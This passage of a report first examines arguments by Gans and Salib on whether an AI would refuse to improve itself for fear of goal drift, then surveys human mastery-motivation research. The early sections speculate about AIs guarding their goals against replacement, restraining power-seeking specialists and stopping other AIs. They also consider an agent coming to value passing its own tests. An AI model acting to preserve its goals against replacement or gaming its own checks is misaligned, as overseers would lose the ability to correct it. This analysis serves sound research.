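Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. In his imagined economy, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paper clip AI starts with no power, and two assumptions limit how it can improve:

- It can improve only by switching on separate AIs with specialized goals.
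- Gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power.

Suppose the AI has enough metal for 100 paper clips. If it switches on a power specialist, the specialist becomes stronger and takes all the metal, so the AI does better to leave it off. Programming the specialist to hand over what it gains might not help, because it could keep accumulating power in case the AI needed more later, using resources the AI wanted for paper clips.

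In Gans's model, the AI does switch on a research specialist, because the specialist might find a way to make 150 paper clips from the same metal and has no power to take the metal away. Fear of a successor therefore restrains the AI's pursuit of power, but the AI still seeks better methods.

Gans acknowledges that the result fails if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goals. Salib calls the model's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. His argument therefore covers more kinds of improvement, including self-retraining, but without a formal model it doesn't show exactly when refusing to improve is an AI's best choice.

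### Safer ways to improve

Critics of Salib's argument reply that an AI could improve in many ways with little risk of changing its goals. It could run on faster processors, learn more about the world, or train narrow programs to help with particular jobs. It could also make copies of itself that are deleted after finishing their work. Salib accepts that better hardware carries fairly little risk, though he thinks a very large increase in speed could still change an AI's priorities.

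The island agents show how much agents can improve by writing notes while the weights of their language models stay fixed. Some of the notes were false, but anyone could read and delete them, which is much easier than finding a changed goal inside a neural network. Salib's argument is therefore stronger against retraining than against self-improvement in general.

Another reply is that an AI could change itself in small steps and keep a backup. Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that a version with changed goals would not want to go back. A backup would then help only if something other than the changed AI decided when to restore it.

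An AI might also accept some risk to its goals if refusing seemed worse, for example because people planned to replace it. Even if most AIs refused, the first to improve might be those that cared least about preserving their goals. Salib's argument would then depend much more on its third claim, since the cautious AIs would need to stop the others.

### Would an agent that values improvement be less cautious?

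Salib's argument is about agents that want ability for the sake of other goals. The same fear may restrain an agent less if it values improvement for its own sake, but that is this report's own inference.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and a 90% chance after an upgrade that leaves the goal intact. If the upgrade changes the goal, the chance of achieving the original one falls to zero. Let q be the probability that the goal survives. The agent should accept the upgrade only if

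0.9q > 0.6

so q must be above 67%.

Now suppose the agent also values the extra ability itself, as much as a 30-point increase in its chance of success, even if its other goals change. The condition becomes

0.9q + 0.3 > 0.6

and q only has to be above 33%. If the goal has an even chance of surviving, the first agent refuses the upgrade and the second accepts it.

The difference shrinks if the second agent cares about continuing to improve, because a changed successor might lose interest. Suppose only 0.1 of the 0.3 comes from this upgrade, and the other 0.2 comes from later ones that the successor will make only if its values survive. The condition is then

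0.9q + 0.1 + 0.2q > 0.6

which requires q to be above 45%. The agent is more cautious than before, but still less cautious than one that wants ability only as a means. It might also expect a changed successor to keep improving anyway, since ability would probably help with the new goals too.

The inference fails if the agent values only its own ability and upgrading means building a separate successor. The successor's skill then adds nothing the agent values, so the threshold returns to 67%. The agent might still be willing to modify itself if it regarded the modified version as the same agent.

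An agent rewarded for getting better might instead learn to value passing its own tests, as the agent in Salib's example learned to value keys. A more capable successor that no longer valued passing those tests could then be a threat to the agent.

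## Human mastery motivation

People of all ages often work at skills that nobody has asked them to learn, such as shaking a rattle or playing the piano. We can read a robot's reward formula and then watch what it does, but with people we can observe only the behaviour, so psychologists have to infer the motivation from what people choose to practise and when they stop.

### The pleasure of having an effect

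In the 1930s and 1940s the leading theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, which traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. A need makes an animal uncomfortable, the animal learns to do whatever relieves the discomfort, and things that regularly come before the relief become rewarding too. According to the textbook page *competence motivation*, psychologists were already questioning whether the theory explained all behaviour by the time Hull published his last major work in 1952.

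In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other outside reward, and he concluded that they had a drive to manipulate things. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) list similar findings in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places.

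A follower of Hull could reply that these animals had learned to like exploring because it had once led to food. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. And a learned reward normally loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals by itself. This comes close to the test of removing every use for a skill and seeing whether the agent still works at it, but the evidence is about exploring and handling things. Harlow's monkeys may have enjoyed moving the parts of the puzzle without caring whether they got better at it.

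The psychologist Robert White connected this kind of behaviour to skill in a 1959 paper, which Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* calls his most famous contribution. He proposed a motive he called effectance, an urge to have effects on one's surroundings. Mammals, and people especially, have to learn most of what they can do. An animal that enjoys making things happen plays and explores whenever it has no urgent need, and so builds competence it can use later. White thought this benefit explains why the pleasure exists, but an animal can play for fun without having the benefit in mind, as a baby does when it shakes a rattle.

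White's original version also required the effect to be new, a condition that Lintunen and colleagues say later texts dropped. This condition makes a large difference to when the reward runs out. A baby rewarded for any effect could be happy with the same rattle forever, whereas a baby rewarded only for new effects gets bored with the rattle and moves on to something else.

### A need for competence

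The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on White's idea in self-determination theory, now one of the most influential theories of motivation. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that people have three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). People need these to do well, much as plants need water, so they do worse when they don't feel competent.

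Deci and Ryan expect people to work on their competence deliberately mainly when they feel ineffective. In one of their examples, a man sits down at a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in the music. He plays for the music and not in order to feel competent, but he would not enjoy it if somebody forced him to play or if he felt unable to master the piece.

The experiments behind the theory fit a reward for skill level somewhat better than a reward for improvement. Compared with no feedback, positive feedback made people more interested in an activity and negative feedback made them less interested. People who are told they are doing badly tend to lose interest, even though they may have the most room to improve. However, they may also conclude that they will never improve, in which case a reward for progress would also predict a loss of interest. Positive feedback increased interest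 only when people felt responsible for their success.

Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies that they conducted with Richard Koestner. It found that tangible rewards such as money reduced intrinsic motivation when people had to earn them through the activity. Deci and Ryan acknowledge that the finding is controversial, and they reject an earlier meta-analysis that disagreed. If they are right, the usual formula for artificial agents, which gives intrinsic reward a fixed weight, does not carry over to people, because in people that weight seems to fall when someone starts paying them for the task.

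### How evolution could reward play

White's explanation leaves open why evolution would make competence rewarding in itself. If competence matters only because it helps animals survive and reproduce, evolution could have made only food and sex rewarding and left each animal to learn that practice helps it get them. Schmidhuber's answer for artificial agents was that learning this might take far too much computation.

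Singh and colleagues studied the question by searching for good rewards in simulated worlds. They separate an agent's fitness, which is how well it does by an outside measure, from its reward, which is what it learns to maximize. They then look for

best reward = the reward whose learners reach the highest average fitness

Rewarding fitness directly is one of the options, so the best reward must do at least as well. They wanted to know when another reward does better.

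In the first simulation, the agent lives in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. Its fitness is the amount of food it eats. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats at the next step. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners vary between lives. So a liking for boxes is useful in every life, but each agent has to learn where its boxes are.

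The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. When food was available throughout an agent's life, these were the values in the best one and in the best of those that rewarded only eating:

| Situation | Rewards only eating | Best reward found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.005 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
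| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.005 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, even if the agent then fails to eat. Agents with this kind of reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close again.

In another version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward for these conditions spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, like monkeys with a puzzle, and were ready when the food arrived. Some of the other rewards favored opening boxes too strongly, and agents with those rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

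The second simulation produced a much larger difference. A bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and cannot see the worm until it gets there. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans carefully, but its model of the world is wrong, because it expects worms where it has found them before. The best reward was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

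where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after ten steps earns 0.89, about six times what eating a worm adds. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they got stuck.

These extra rewards help because the agents are limited. The box agents have short lives, and the bird cannot remember which corridors it has already checked. A reward for eating would have been enough in the box world if the agents had unlimited time, an unchanging world and a learning method that always finds the best policy. People also have short lives and imperfect models of the world, so the argument plausibly applies to them too.

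The two winning rewards, though, are for opening boxes and for doing something the bird has not done lately, not for getting better. Skill follows from both, which is the arrangement White described. The simulations therefore make it believable that evolution gave people a taste for play and exploration. They are weaker support for the idea that it gave people a reward for improvement itself.

### What people track when they choose what to learn

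More direct evidence on improvement comes from experiments in which people choose what to practice. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, 2021) showed 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the monsters' looks predicted their food by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random, so there was nothing to learn.

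After 15 practice turns with each family, participants had 250 turns to use as they liked. They earned $1 regardless of how well they did. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could for a test and told the other 186 to choose whatever they wished.

| Result | Free to choose | Told to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns spent on the easiest family | 33% | 21% |
| Turns spent on the random family | 23% | 37% |
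| Mastered at least two families | 120 of 186 (65%) | 146 of 196 (74%) |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 52 of 186 (28%) | 88 of 196 (45%) |

More than a quarter of the participants who chose freely mastered every learnable family, with no test or extra pay, while over a third mastered one or none. Instructing people to learn helped, but it also led them to spend more than a third of their turns on the one family they could not learn.

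To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each person:

appeal of a family = a × recent success rate + b × recent learning progress

Both quantities are calculated from the person's last 15 guesses about that family. A positive *a* means the person prefers families they are already good at, and a positive *b* means they prefer families where their success rate is changing. The formula with both terms gave the best fit for more than 70% of people in each group, after a penalty for its extra complexity.

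This is good evidence that people keep track of their progress, but it does not show that most people seek it. The average value of b was close to zero in both groups, and individual values varied widely above and below zero. The measure of progress was also an absolute value, so a family could become more appealing because the person was getting worse at it.

Of the people who chose mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly preferred families with a low success rate. A low success rate can mean either that a family is hard or that it is random, so the second group wasted more turns. However, some of the difference may be due to reverse causation, because a person who happens to be good at the hard rule will experience more progress on it.

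In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues watched 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game about finding hidden characters. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and both learning progress and novelty influenced their choices.

A success rate can miss real progress. Someone trying every combination on a lock fails until the very last attempt, but each failure rules out one combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people count this hidden progress. Over 144 turns, 175 university students chose which of six potions to make and tried to find the right ingredients in the right order. Each potion had either 12 or 24 possible recipes, and students earned nothing for success. The researchers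 measured how much of the search was left:

search remaining = 1 − recipes tried / recipes possible

This drops to 0 once the student finds the recipe. Suppose a student has tried 9 of the 12 possible recipes for a blue potion without success, and none of the 12 for a red one. The success rate for both is still zero, but only a quarter of the search for the blue recipe remains. Students generally preferred potions like the blue one.

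Molinaro and colleagues compared several models of these choices. A model based on success rates and how much searching remained best described about 63% of the students, and a version that also included how the recipes were related best described another 22%. A model based on ordinary learning progress best described only about 12%. Many students stayed with one potion until they had solved it, perhaps partly to save memory, since it is easier to avoid repeating failed recipes when working on one potion at a time. Allowing for a general tendency to repeat choices did not change the result, but this does not fully rule out the memory explanation.

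### Skill beyond any use

Some people in both experiments acquired surplus capability, since knowing what a cartoon monster eats has no practical use. They gave up very little to acquire it. Ten's participants had to complete 250 turns in any case, so learning the harder rules meant only some effort and a few more wrong guesses.

Some people give up a lot of time to get better at a hobby. A club chess player with no hope of prize money may spend hundreds of evenings studying endgames, and some people practise for years to finish a video game a few seconds faster. They could have spent that time on paid work, their families or sleep. If they gain nothing else from the practice, they are seeking surplus capability.

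Popular hobbies are hard to interpret because they nearly always offer rewards besides improvement. Chess ratings measure small improvements, and players matched with opponents of similar strength win about half the time, the rate at which learnability is highest. But ratings and close games also appeal to people who like winning or being seen to win. Plenty of people also play chess for decades without studying it or getting noticeably better, apparently because they enjoy using the skill they have.

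Seeing what people do once they have mastered everything on offer would be more informative, and the potion experiment provides limited evidence of this. A student who tried recipes systematically would need about 51 attempts on average to find all six, which leaves many of the 144 turns free. Some students who had learned every potion began to alternate between them, as if checking or rehearsing what they knew. But the experiment ended with a test on all the potions, so students who expected a test had a practical reason to rehearse.

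Another eight students did nearly the opposite, repeatedly making a small set of potions they already succeeded at. Their success rate was 67% when they chose the potions and 46% when the researchers did. A reward for success, but not one for improvement, would produce this behaviour. Eight people out of 175 is too few to say much about how common the pattern is.

### Levelling off

Most everyday skills stop improving well before they reach any physical limit. People type and drive for decades at a standard that is good enough. Xiang and Gershman's planner also stops improving when extra competence brings no reward, so levelling off looks like evidence that people improve only as a means to something else.

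A plateau in skill is weaker evidence about a person's motive than it seems, because a reward for improvement also shrinks as improvement slows. Suppose a guitarist gains 8 points of skill in her first year, 4 in her second and 2 in her third, and could gain 5 points in a first year on the violin. If she enjoys making progress, she should switch to the violin after one year. If she enjoys playing well, she should stay with the guitar. If she only wants to earn money playing at weddings, she should stop practising once she is good enough to be hired. Her guitar playing eventually levels off in all three cases, so what she does next is better evidence of her motive. A person who drops one hobby only to start another from scratch looks more like someone seeking progress than someone planning for a later payoff.

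Xiang and Gershman cite a field experiment as evidence for planning. Robinson, Gallus and colleagues reported in 2021 that students who received awards for perfect attendance attended less school the following month. The students knew the award was a one-off.

But the comparison with the planner is loose, because attending school is not a skill that grows with practice. The simulated planner also keeps the competence it has gained, and its reward remains available, while the students attended less after a reward that they could not earn again. Foresight alone does not explain the drop. A planning student who had already won the award would still have every reason to attend that applied before anyone mentioned it, so attendance should have returned to normal, not fallen below it.

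Deci and Ryan's account fits better, because in their early experiments payment left people less interested than they had been at the start. The title of Robinson and colleagues' paper, *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, suggests that students may instead have taken the award as a sign that they were attending more than the school expected. Neither explanation depends on whether the students wanted to get better at anything, so the experiment is poor evidence for or against a drive to improve.

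### A drive, foresight or status

People who practise more than they need to may simply value getting better. They may instead be preparing for needs they cannot yet foresee, as when someone learns a language that might one day help them get a job. Or they may want to be admired, to belong to a group or to beat a rival.

The first two explanations can both be right. Evolution may have favoured a drive because its results were often useful, even if the person who has it has no use in mind. Evidence that play is useful in the long run therefore does not show that players plan ahead. To find out what motivates an individual, researchers have to change what that individual expects.

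Researchers could test this with Ten's monsters by telling half the participants that the same monsters will return next week in a paid task, and the other half that nobody will ever use these rules again. Planners should learn more in the first group, while people who enjoy improving should learn about as much in both. The participants who chose freely in the original experiment were close to the second condition, and 28% of them still learned everything. That counts against the narrow explanation that they planned to use these particular rules later, but some of them may have believed that practice at working out rules is useful in general.

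Age provides another test. In Zhu and Zhao's model, a planner should practise less when fewer steps remain, and eventually not at all. A 75-year-old who takes up the piano has relatively few years to use the skill. If older people kept starting new skills as often as younger ones, after allowing for health and free time, planning would be a poor explanation. But playing simple tunes can be enjoyable within weeks, so practice may be rewarding much sooner than it seems.

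Status is unlikely to explain why babies practise, but researchers could test whether it motivates older people by hiding the results. Someone who practises for admiration should practise less if nobody will ever find out how good they have become. Observing people practising alone is not enough, since they may be preparing for a public game. Removing other people altogether would also be a mistake. Deci and Ryan describe a 1976 study in which children showed very little intrinsic motivation for an interesting activity when the adult in the room ignored them, so company can evidently matter even when there is no status to gain. A fair test would provide friendly company in both conditions and vary only whether others can learn how skilled the person has become.

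None of these tests measures how strong the drive is. To measure it, researchers could pay people a few cents per turn to stay with an activity they have mastered, and raise the amount until they stop choosing to learn. People might turn down the money because they are bored, so the experiment should also offer something new with nothing to learn in it, like the random monsters. If people gave up money for the learnable activity but not for the random one, boredom would not explain their choice. If the skill were also useless and the results hidden, the amount they gave up would be a reasonable measure of how much they value improvement for its own sake.

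### How far people resemble artificial agents

People most closely resemble these artificial agents in how they choose activities. A person who prefers monsters on which her success rate is changing follows much the same rule as the scheduler in CURIOUS. The human experiments don't establish whether people, unlike the robot arm, also find progress rewarding. Desvaux and colleagues describe the hypothesis that noticing one's own progress is itself rewarding and so leads to more exploration. But the fitted formulas describe only choices. Progress might direct people's attention without giving them pleasure, and researchers would need to measure enjoyment as well as choice to find out.

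People have other needs, which limit how far a drive for mastery can go. A chess player gets hungry, tired and lonely, and has to go to work. Some levelling off may therefore reflect competition from these needs rather than a weak interest in improving. The agents that Singh and colleagues simulated had only food and boxes to balance, and finding a good balance still took a search through 54,000 rewards. An artificial agent rewarded only for competence has no competing needs, so the limits we see in people are not a reason to expect similar limits in such an agent.

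Surplus is also harder to identify in people than in robots, because a robot's designers decide what its tasks are and nobody assigns people their tasks in this way. For example, nearly all of chess is surplus if we judge by what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but none of it is if we judge by what a club player wants to do.
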